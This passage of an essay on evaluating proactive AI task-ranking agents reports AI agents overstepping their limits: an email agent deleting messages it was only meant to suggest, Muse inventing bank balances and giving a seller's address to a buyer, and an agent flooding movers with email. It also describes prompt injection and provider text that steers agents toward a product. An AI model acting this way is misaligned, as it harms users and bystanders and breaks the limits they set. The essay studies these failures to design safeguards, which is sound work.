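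Explanations can have the opposite effect. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Dana might likewise find "the report has the larger cost of delay" convincing, although it doesn't mention the missing fact.

People seem to rely less on wrong suggestions when they have to think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about food with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

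People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

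This is compatible with automation bias because it depends on people seeing the errors. Dana sees a next-action tool's false alarms but rarely its misses. She may abandon a tool that shows her two unnecessary items a day and keep one that misses a task every week without her noticing. This gives a developer who wants to keep users a reason to have the tool raise fewer items, although that usually means more misses.

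The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting Dana reorder tasks might keep her from abandoning a good tool after one morning of bad suggestions.

### What has gone wrong in real inboxes

In the best-known case, an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost her instruction to wait. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails and that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to its host computer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, so the extent of the loss is less certain than the headlines suggested.

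Yue had tried to make the agent cautious. She wrote that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It is unclear whether the agent picked the right emails, but it clearly failed in intervention depth, because she had asked for suggestions and it carried them out.

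Muse sent Meta employees messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). One man was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it also gave him two bank balances, exact to the cent. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the accounts were someone else's.

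Muse made up the balances. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Muse chose wrongly here, since it should have sent no message. A model that has to produce a message when nothing needs attention is likely to produce a false alarm, and an exact figure makes the false alarm look as if it came from a record.

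Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she said she had never let it read. The reminder itself may have been correct, but she objected to Muse having access to the message. Meta's spokesperson said Android users must opt in to sharing notifications, but a colleague had found the permission switched on by default. The spokesperson also said employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so customers may not have the same problems.

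Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Matt Robb had Muse handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and Robb found out only after the buyer had come to his building. Meta was investigating, and said that in similar reports Muse had followed instructions and asked properly. Robb had chosen the task, so the fault lay in how far Muse went or in how its permissions were set or interpreted.

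The best-documented failure by a dot was in carrying out a task. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) retells the account that a co-founder of the start-up Plato gave Business Insider. He asked a dot to organise an office move, and within a few days it sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers. When somebody proposed meeting at 9:00, the dot sent a separate email to ask whether that meant Pacific time. The movers complained that they couldn't keep up, and after several days he still had no confirmed booking.

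Whenever the dot came back to him with questions, he had told it to manage alone. It kept asking, but emailed other people instead. A system that reviews messages one at a time may have classed each email as harmless, because the harm came from how many there were. If Dana sets her tool never to interrupt her, she should check whether it interrupts her colleagues instead.

Omissions rarely make the news, but *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026) describes one. Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, built a bot that summarises messages from his children's schools. On 10 October, the weekly summary left out the schools' messaging app, with no indication that it was missing. Cox could notice this failure of discovery only because he knew that the app existed and usually had something in it. A single missing message from an app that did appear in the summary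 would have been much harder to notice.

There seem to be no comparable public accounts of Duet, but this is only weak evidence that it is safer, because it is the newest of the three and Anthropic still limits access to it. Published incidents are also a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is, because people notice and write about strangers at the door or hundreds of emails but can't report a missed task they still don't know about.

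### How other people can change the ranking

A tool that ranks Dana's tasks also gives everyone who writes to her a reason to influence it, most simply by marking every request urgent. Suppose a colleague's request takes 15 minutes and each hour of delay actually causes 3 units of harm. Under Smith's rule it scores 12 and should go last. If the tool assigns 30 units an hour to anything marked urgent, the request scores 120 and goes first.

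The colleague's request is then done five and a half hours sooner, which saves 16.5 units. Dana's other three tasks each finish 15 minutes later, which adds 42.5, so everyone else loses more than the colleague gains. Colleagues who label their requests honestly will notice that they are waiting longer, and once they all write "urgent" too, the tool can't use the word to identify which requests are urgent.

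Outsiders can also make a message look important. Scammers usually make their messages seem urgent and valuable, the two qualities a ranking is based on. Apple Mail's automatic sorting put an email about a fake refund of 376 francs at the top of a journalist's "Important" messages, according to heise online's *New AI sorting*. Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024) reports that an earlier test version of Apple's email features seemed to judge importance from the text and ignore the sender's address.

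A more direct method is to plant text that the model treats as an instruction. Language models receive their user's instructions and other people's messages as one stream of text, and can confuse the two. The companies' approval rules don't cover the order of the list, so they can't protect it.

Companies that sell products or services can also steer suggestions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, simulated a provider that controlled only the text about its own product and couldn't see anything about the user. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models played users in three test environments.

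When the provider's text contained steering instructions, users simulated by models were more likely to choose its product in all 18 combinations. The average increases in the three environments were 77, 47 and 34 percentage points. The product always met the user's core requirements, but it was sometimes worse and more expensive than the alternatives. Real people may be harder to persuade than the simulated users.

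The agent could argue for the provider's product using true facts about the user, such as a real need that the product met. Connecting the product correctly to the user's needs mattered more than adding detail. Dana could therefore get a suggestion with an accurate, personal reason that was still worse than the advice she would have had without the provider's text. She would need to see the alternatives to notice this.

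### What the safeguards would catch

Showing the **runner-up and the reason** would help most with Dana's approval, if the reason names the fact that would change the order. She can read "The approval would come first if anyone is waiting for it" in a few seconds. Even stopping to ask her would be worthwhile if there is more than about a 2% chance that somebody is waiting, because a one-minute question at 9:00 loses about 2.8 units, while missing that fact loses 135.

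No published study appears to have tested this safeguard directly on a work queue. The experiments with explanations suggest that an ordinary justification could make matters worse. The experiments in which people had to think first suggest also trying to have Dana name her own first task before she sees the tool's. She might then remember the colleagues without prompting.

A **list of what the tool deferred** would show Dana that it had found the approval and put it last. Proactivity-Gym found that agents seldom mention a deferred task, but it didn't measure whether mentioning one helps anyone. The list can't include tasks that the tool read but failed to recognize, as happened in most of AutoBuddy-Bench's misses. It also has to be short, because nobody will read 266 lines about messages that need no action.

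A separate line about sources would address another part of the problem. Cox's bot now checks the schools' app on every run and puts a warning at the top of the summary if it can't. His template for such bots also drops any item that has no source. That rule should have stopped Muse's bank balances if ordinary code enforced it. But these rules come from one household's experience, and Cox reports no comparison with and without them.

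**Undo** works only if the agent can't damage it. On 4 November, law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). This single recovery doesn't show how reliably undo works. Undo also can't make a stranger forget an address they have read, or give five hours back to three colleagues.

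**Limits on irreversible acts** should be part of the software's permissions as well as the agent's instructions, which it can lose, as Yue's did. Such limits are not a complete solution. In the overreach experiment described earlier, one of the few direct tests of them, user-written rules did worse than prompts in the early analysis. Limits should also cover totals. A cap of three emails a day to any one person would have stopped most of the office-move messages, even if each one had passed review.

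Limits, undo and approvals address wrong actions. To catch omissions, Dana needs a second check of the same messages. Siegler currently gets morning summaries from Muse, dots and Duet, so the other two left out any item that appears in only one. Comparing summaries may well catch more omissions than asking one tool to rate its confidence, though all three can miss the same item.

### Who is responsible for a missed task

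Siegler jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this" is the new excuse for not answering. A similar excuse didn't work for Inland Fireworks, an Australian company. It asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks, and the chatbot gave it a wrong email address. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline. The commissioner refused to accept it or allow more time, and the company faces a bill of more than $100,000 for the destruction of the fireworks, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*.

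That decision was about a deadline and a wrong answer that the company could have checked. It did not address whether the chatbot's maker owed the company anything. But Dana's customer is likely to take the same view and hold Dana and her employer responsible if the contract answer is late, whichever software they use.

Within the company, a fair division of blame would depend on who could have prevented the miss. If Dana never connected the chat app, the tool could not have found the question. If her employer told staff to stop reading their inboxes and rely on the tool, she should not take all the blame for trusting it. If the tool read the message and classed it as needing no action, the vendor bears more of the blame. OpenAI warns users that dots can make mistakes and that they should check the results, but checking the results would not show Dana a question the tool had left out.

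Her employer can tell these cases apart only if the tool records when it read each message and how it classified it, including the hundreds it set aside. A log of completed actions won't show this. With the fuller record, her employer could trace the problem with the customer's question to a missing connection, a late check or a wrong judgement. That record would show her manager a good deal about her correspondence, so she should have some control over who can open it.

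## How would anyone know whether it chose well?

If Dana approves the design first, she can't see how the day would have turned out if she had answered the customer first. Her records look complete because she does both tasks either way, but they leave out this counterfactual. An evaluator can check a draft against the contract and a missed task against the inbox, but has no similar record to check a choice against.

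Search companies have the same problem. In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that a search log records how people reacted to the page they saw, but usually can't show how they would have reacted to a different one. A search engine at least gets a reaction within seconds. If Dana spends a morning on next year's product plan, the benefit may take a year to appear, and by then thousands of other choices will have affected the same results.

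There is also no agreed right answer. Smith's rule, earliest deadline first, and largest cost of delay first each gave Dana the best order for a different goal, so an evaluator has to pick a goal before calling any of those orders wrong.

### Measures that are easy to collect

One measure is how often the tool picks the task Dana would have picked, but a tool can score well on it by copying her habits, good or bad. If she picks the best task on 70% of mornings, a perfect tool would score 70%, and a tool that always copied her would score 100%.

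Acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that Dana follows, is flawed for a different reason, which is that people tend to take whatever is at the top. Radlinski and Joachims's *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports a study in which volunteers searched with Google and expert judges later rated the results. When the top result was better than the second, people clicked on the top one 36 times out of 64 and on the second 4 times. When the second was better, they still clicked on the top one more often, 19 times out of 56, and on the second 13 times. So acceptance does depend on quality, but a tool can get a respectable rate with poor suggestions.

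Counting completed tasks favours small ones, and the count can also be a poor measure of what the work is meant to achieve. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study of software developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than developers who didn't. AI use also led to more releases in popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

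An employer could instead ask experienced managers to rank the tasks in a sample of queues, then score the tool against their rankings. There seems to be no published figure for how often such experts agree on which office task should come first. People disagree even about whether an email contains a commitment, so managers may well disagree about which task to put first.

Experts may also lack the facts. In an example from Li and colleagues, a judge would naturally rate Tom Cruise's official website as highly relevant to the search "tom cruise", but search logs suggest that people who type his name often want news about him. Similarly, a manager who ranks Dana's queue may not know that the designer is about to send a new version. Even when experts agree, they can be wrong, as a trial of AI coding tools showed.

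### Slower, but sure they were faster

Asking workers how much time a tool saved them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR paid 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

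Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

This result is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers, but it is still useful evidence about how well people judge their work in hindsight. The developers had just worked both with and without AI, and their estimates were still off by about 40 percentage points. Dana would have less to go on if she reviewed her week on Friday, because she never does the same day's tasks in two different orders. She may be better at judging which task mattered than how long one took, but the trial didn't test that.

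METR's later attempts show how hard the measurement has become. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

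METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. A company that tests a next-action tool by taking it away some of the time should expect similar behaviour.

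Meanwhile, self-reported gains have grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question defined value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Gains in speed and value can differ because a tool changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document always takes an hour, but AI cuts a code change from five hours to one. The engineer now finishes four of each, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, so output appears to have tripled when measured by time. But its value has grown by a factor of only about 2.2 under the example's formula, which rewards a balance of the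 two.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Suppose Dana's tool suggests a market comparison that would take ten hours by hand but takes her half an hour with the tool's help. She can truthfully report that the tool saved her nine and a half hours, although she would never have done the comparison without it. Time saved is especially likely to overstate the value of a next-action tool, because the tool can both suggest the task and make it quick.

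Having a model estimate the savings doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven staff members and got savings factors from about 1.5 to 13, but the researcher who ran the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

A newer design gives everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Fixing the task prevents participants from holding back unpleasant ones, but it also removes the choice of task, so this design can't test the main job of a next-action tool.

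### What a simulated user can show

An evaluator can get the missing counterfactual from a simulation by restarting the same morning and having the tool pick the other task. The evaluator also needs a simulated user who reacts to what the tool does. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a simulated phone called PARE.

A language model plays the user and has to move through the phone's apps screen by screen, as a person would. The assistant watches these actions and can read from all the apps directly, but it can't change anything until the user accepts a proposal. The user is told to reject proposals that are vague or misread the situation. Each of the test's 143 scenarios has a goal that the designers set beforehand.

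Nathani and colleagues tested seven models, the strongest of which date from 2025. The simulated user accepted 78% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, but the model achieved the goal in only 42% of runs. The gap was wider for the small model Qwen 3 4B, with 64% acceptance and 19% success. These results suggest that acceptance is a poor measure of success.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempted each scenario four times. It succeeded at least once in 61% of scenarios, but all four times in only 18%. If each run had independently had a 42% chance of success, it would have succeeded all four times in about 3% of scenarios. Some scenarios were therefore consistently easier for it than others, and a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

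The team also counted how often the user ignored a proposal and went to read more first, which suggests that the proposal came too early. This happened with 18% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals and 75% of Gemma 3 4B's. A next-action tool could record how often Dana does the same, which would be more informative than a plain count of refusals.

The models' ranking held up when Nathani and colleagues used different models to simulate the user. But they note that simulated users may not capture fatigue, emotional state or multitasking. A tired Dana might accept a proposal at 16:30 that she would have rejected at 9:00. PARE's simulated users also don't differ in how much they trust the assistant, and the scenarios may not cover tasks that last several days.

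The values in a simulation also come from its designers. A simulated office might deduct 40 units an hour when three colleagues are blocked, but a designer chose that number. The simulation can test whether a tool acts sensibly on the facts it has, but it can't show how much is actually lost when a colleague in Dana's office is blocked.

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions held in March 2026. Participants thought that accuracy and task completion don't show whether an agent stepped in at the right time, respected what the user intended and avoided overreach. They wanted studies that follow people for longer than one session, and they warned that engagement is a poor sign of benefit.

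The report's suggested measures include timing, mental burden and whether users can contest what an agent does. They don't explicitly include whether another task would have been worth more, although participants asked what the alternatives to a suggestion were.

### Showing the second choice on purpose

A company can partly learn from real work what would have happened if the tool had chosen differently, by having it sometimes show its second choice first. The tool ranks the queue, picks one of the top two tasks at random to show first, and records the probability of that pick. Radlinski and Joachims used a similar method for search results, randomly swapping neighbouring results so that none moved more than one place.

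If the tool shows its second choice on 20 of 100 days, those 20 days are the only direct evidence of how a tool that always showed the second choice would have done. With more options, there is less evidence about each. In an example from *contextual* (2018), a guide to a statistics package, a program chooses each of ten options equally often, so only about 1,000 of 10,000 records match what any one alternative program would have chosen.

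Those 20 days may also be unusual. Suppose the tool shows its second choice on 30% of the 50 days when its top two choices are close, and on 10% of the 50 days when they aren't. It then shows the second choice on 15 close days and 5 clear ones. If the second choice brings 10 units of benefit on a close day and 2 on a clear one, its average benefit over those 20 days is 8. If the tool had shown it on all 100 days, the average would have been 6.

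The remedy is to divide each day's benefit by the probability of what the tool showed:

estimated average = (1 ÷ *n*) × the sum of (benefit ÷ probability).

Here *n* is the total number of days, and the sum covers only the days when the tool showed what the alternative would have picked. The close days contribute 15 × 10 ÷ 0.3 = 500 and the clear days 5 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 100. Dividing the total by 100 days gives 6, which is right.

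Small probabilities make the estimate less reliable because it then depends mostly on a few days. In Li and colleagues' formula, the variance is proportional to (1 ÷ *p*) − 1 when *p* is the same every day. That quantity is 1 if the tool shows the second choice on half of days, 4 if it does so on a fifth of days, and 19 if it does so on one day in twenty.

Li and colleagues nevertheless advise against choosing evenly among all the options, because some may be bad for users and a better policy will probably resemble the current one. But if a tool stops trying apparently poor options too soon, it leaves little evidence for judging alternatives later. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) found this trade-off in its experiments.

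Getting enough data is harder at work than in search. Li and colleagues collected about 15 million search pages in a week from a small share of users. Dana would need 6,000 years to make that many choices at ten per working day. If the measured outcome of her day varies by about 200 units for unrelated reasons, then 80 days with one choice and 20 with the other would measure the difference between them to within about 98 units either way. With ten users like her, the margin would be about 31 units.

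### Who measures the result

Randomising can expose the mistake about Dana's three blocked colleagues, but only if the tool doesn't score its own choices. The mistake put the approval last, so swapping the top two tasks at 9:00 would leave it there. At 10:00, with the customer's question answered, the top two are the report and the approval. If a random swap then puts the approval first, the day's total loss is 550 units instead of 670.

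But the tool still rates the approval's delay at 8 units an hour, so the swap raised its estimated total for delay from 494 to 502, and it would learn that the swap was a mistake. Information about the result has to come from outside the tool, in this case from the colleagues. A short weekly question about whose work had held them up might be enough.

The comparison should also cover the whole day, because choosing one task delays the others. It should group days by what the tool showed, even when Dana did something else. If she follows the second choice mainly on easy days, dropping the days when she ignored it would make that choice look better than it is.

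No amount of swapping can test a task that the tool never found, since that task had no chance of appearing.

### Randomising several times a day

Health researchers test reminders and prompts with a related method, the micro-randomised trial. An app repeatedly randomises whether to send a prompt, and researchers measure what happens soon afterwards, as *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains. Each person provides many comparisons, more than 100 in four months even with a daily reminder, according to *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support*.

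*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes one such trial, HeartSteps V1, in which 37 adults used an app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to suggest a short walk. It sent nothing if the person was unavailable, such as when they were already walking. The trial therefore allowed up to 210 decisions per person.

Dana's tool could do the same with its suggestions, except when she is in a meeting. The trial would show whether a suggestion at 11:00 helps more than silence, and whether the benefit fades as she gets used to the tool. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a trial that can test for fading by comparing how well reminders work over the study period.

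Its main outcome is whether people log a meal within two hours of a reminder. Dana's report takes four hours, so if the trial counted only what she finished within two, starting the report would get no credit and clearing small requests would score well. Counting completed tasks has the same fault. A longer window would be fairer, but later suggestions would then affect the result.

These trials also can't easily measure long-term benefits, because everyone gets prompts at some times and not at others. The protocol in *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* therefore has no control group for its long-term outcomes. To find out whether Dana's team is better off after six months, a company needs to compare it with people who work without the tool.

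### Turning the tool off

The most familiar design gives the tool to some people and not to others. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute randomly split 500 people into groups with and without AI and gave them set tasks. A company could randomly assign the tool by day, person or team.

Switching the tool on or off each day is convenient, but work spills over from one day to the next. If Dana knows that the tool will return on Tuesday, she may save Monday's tedious tasks for it, much as METR's developers held back tasks, and Tuesday then starts with a longer queue. Switching weekly instead reduces this spillover, and the company could keep the schedule secret until each week starts.

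Randomising by person makes it harder to hold back tasks, but METR notes that it worsens the problem of people refusing to take part and is less likely to detect a real effect. The comparison is also biased when people share work. If Dana's tool gets her to approve designs sooner, colleagues without the tool benefit too, and the measured difference shrinks. If her tool sends them many questions, they get slower and the tool looks better than it is.

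A company can avoid most of this by randomising teams that rarely work together, but it may have few such teams. With four teams, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the tool, so those two would have a one in six chance of doing best even if the tool had no effect.

Turning off the whole tool also can't show whether its choices helped, because a team might do better with the tool on just because it writes good drafts, even if it chooses badly. To test the choices alone, both groups should have the same tool with the same drafts, but one group's tasks should be listed by earliest deadline. If the tool's own ranking doesn't lead to better results than that, it probably isn't adding much.

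### Experimenting on people's real work

A random swap can harm people who never agreed to take part. In the health trial described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, a university ethics board approved the plan and the consent procedures before anyone enrolled. Dana could consent too, but her customer and the three colleagues might not know about the trial.

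Limiting swaps to close calls keeps the expected harm small. If Dana answers the customer before she approves the design, the day's total loss is 550 units instead of 535. Doing this on a fifth of days would add 3 units a day on average, or about 0.6%. The tool should never swap a task if that could make Dana miss a deadline, and the trial should exclude legal and safety work.

That calculation uses the estimates the trial is meant to test, so a swap that looks harmless may not be. Dana should always be able to override a swap, and the company should stop the trial if colleagues report serious delays. It should also tell the people who regularly depend on her that the trial is running, even if it doesn't say which days are affected.

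Consent is less free when an employer asks for it. Dana may worry that refusing will look uncooperative, or that her manager will use the results to judge her. An employer can ease both worries by letting staff give their refusal to someone other than their manager and by keeping individual results out of performance reviews.

### Failures too rare to see

A tool can improve the average day and still occasionally make a disastrous choice, and a trial may be too short to include one. If the tool makes 300 choices with no serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, because a tool that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 300 choices without a serious failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

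At 2,500 choices a year, a 1% rate means 25 serious failures. Lowering that limit to one a year would take about 7,500 choices without a serious failure. Dana would need three years to record that many. Fifty users would need three weeks, but their combined record could hide a weakness that affects only people with her kind of work.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that every choice is equally likely to fail. PARE's results suggest that failures cluster in particular kinds of task. If 290 of the 300 choices involved routine approvals, finding no failures would be weak evidence that the tool chooses well when contracts are involved.

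It also assumes that somebody notices every failure, which is unlikely when the failure is a missed task. If reviewers catch only half of missed tasks and find none in 300 choices, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 50 a year. An evaluator therefore has to search for missed tasks instead of waiting for complaints.

A company could borrow a method from search research. Radlinski and Joachims describe how judges at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, assess the top results from every competing system. The company could similarly pool the tasks that several tools found, add the ones Dana wrote down herself, and have somebody read a random sample of the messages that all the tools set aside. It would still miss any task that appeared in none of these sources.

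A company can also create the rare cases on purpose. Colleagues who know about the test could put requests where they are easy to miss, such as an urgent question at the end of a long thread. If the tool misses 3 of 50, the company has learned more than it would from months of ordinary mail, although it can't infer the everyday miss rate from cases designed to be hard.

### A staged evaluation

Kaur and colleagues list permission ladders and reversible suggestions among the ideas worth developing for proactive agents. The proposal below combines these with the methods above. None of the studies described here has tested the whole sequence. A company should adjust the thresholds to the harm a mistake could do.

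| Stage | What the tool may do | Test to pass before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent ranking | Rank the queue without showing anyone | No serious miss among 300 serious tasks from a pooled search, and the same top task when the messages load in a different order |
| Suggestions | Show Dana a first task and a runner-up | Lower total cost of delay than earliest deadline first, with colleagues reporting the delays and a 95% interval that excludes zero |
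| Reversible acts | File documents, prepare drafts and make changes that Dana can undo | For each kind of act, few enough mistakes to justify acting without asking, and proof that users notice planted mistakes in time to undo them |
| Wider authority | Do specified kinds of irreversible act alone | Continued checks, including a comparison of whole teams over several months |

Silent ranking puts nobody's work at risk, so that stage is the right time to look for misses. It can't show whether the tool's choices are better than Dana's, because all the results come from what she did. Looking only at days when she agreed with the tool wouldn't help, since those may be the easy days.

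The second stage tests the choice itself and will probably take the longest. A tool that fails there could still be useful for finding tasks or preparing drafts. The company could keep those functions and let Dana do the ranking.

From the third stage on, the tool should earn permission separately for each kind of action. Some actions, such as agreeing to contract terms, may never happen often enough to show whether the tool can be trusted with them. The tool should keep asking before it takes those actions, however well it does elsewhere.

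After a serious failure, the company should move the tool back a stage for that kind of act. It should do the same when the model changes, because newer models sometimes do worse, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on AutoBuddy-Bench. Repeating the silent stage need not take long. If 50 users each have ten tasks a day and one task in twenty is serious, the company will have 300 serious tasks to check after 12 working days.
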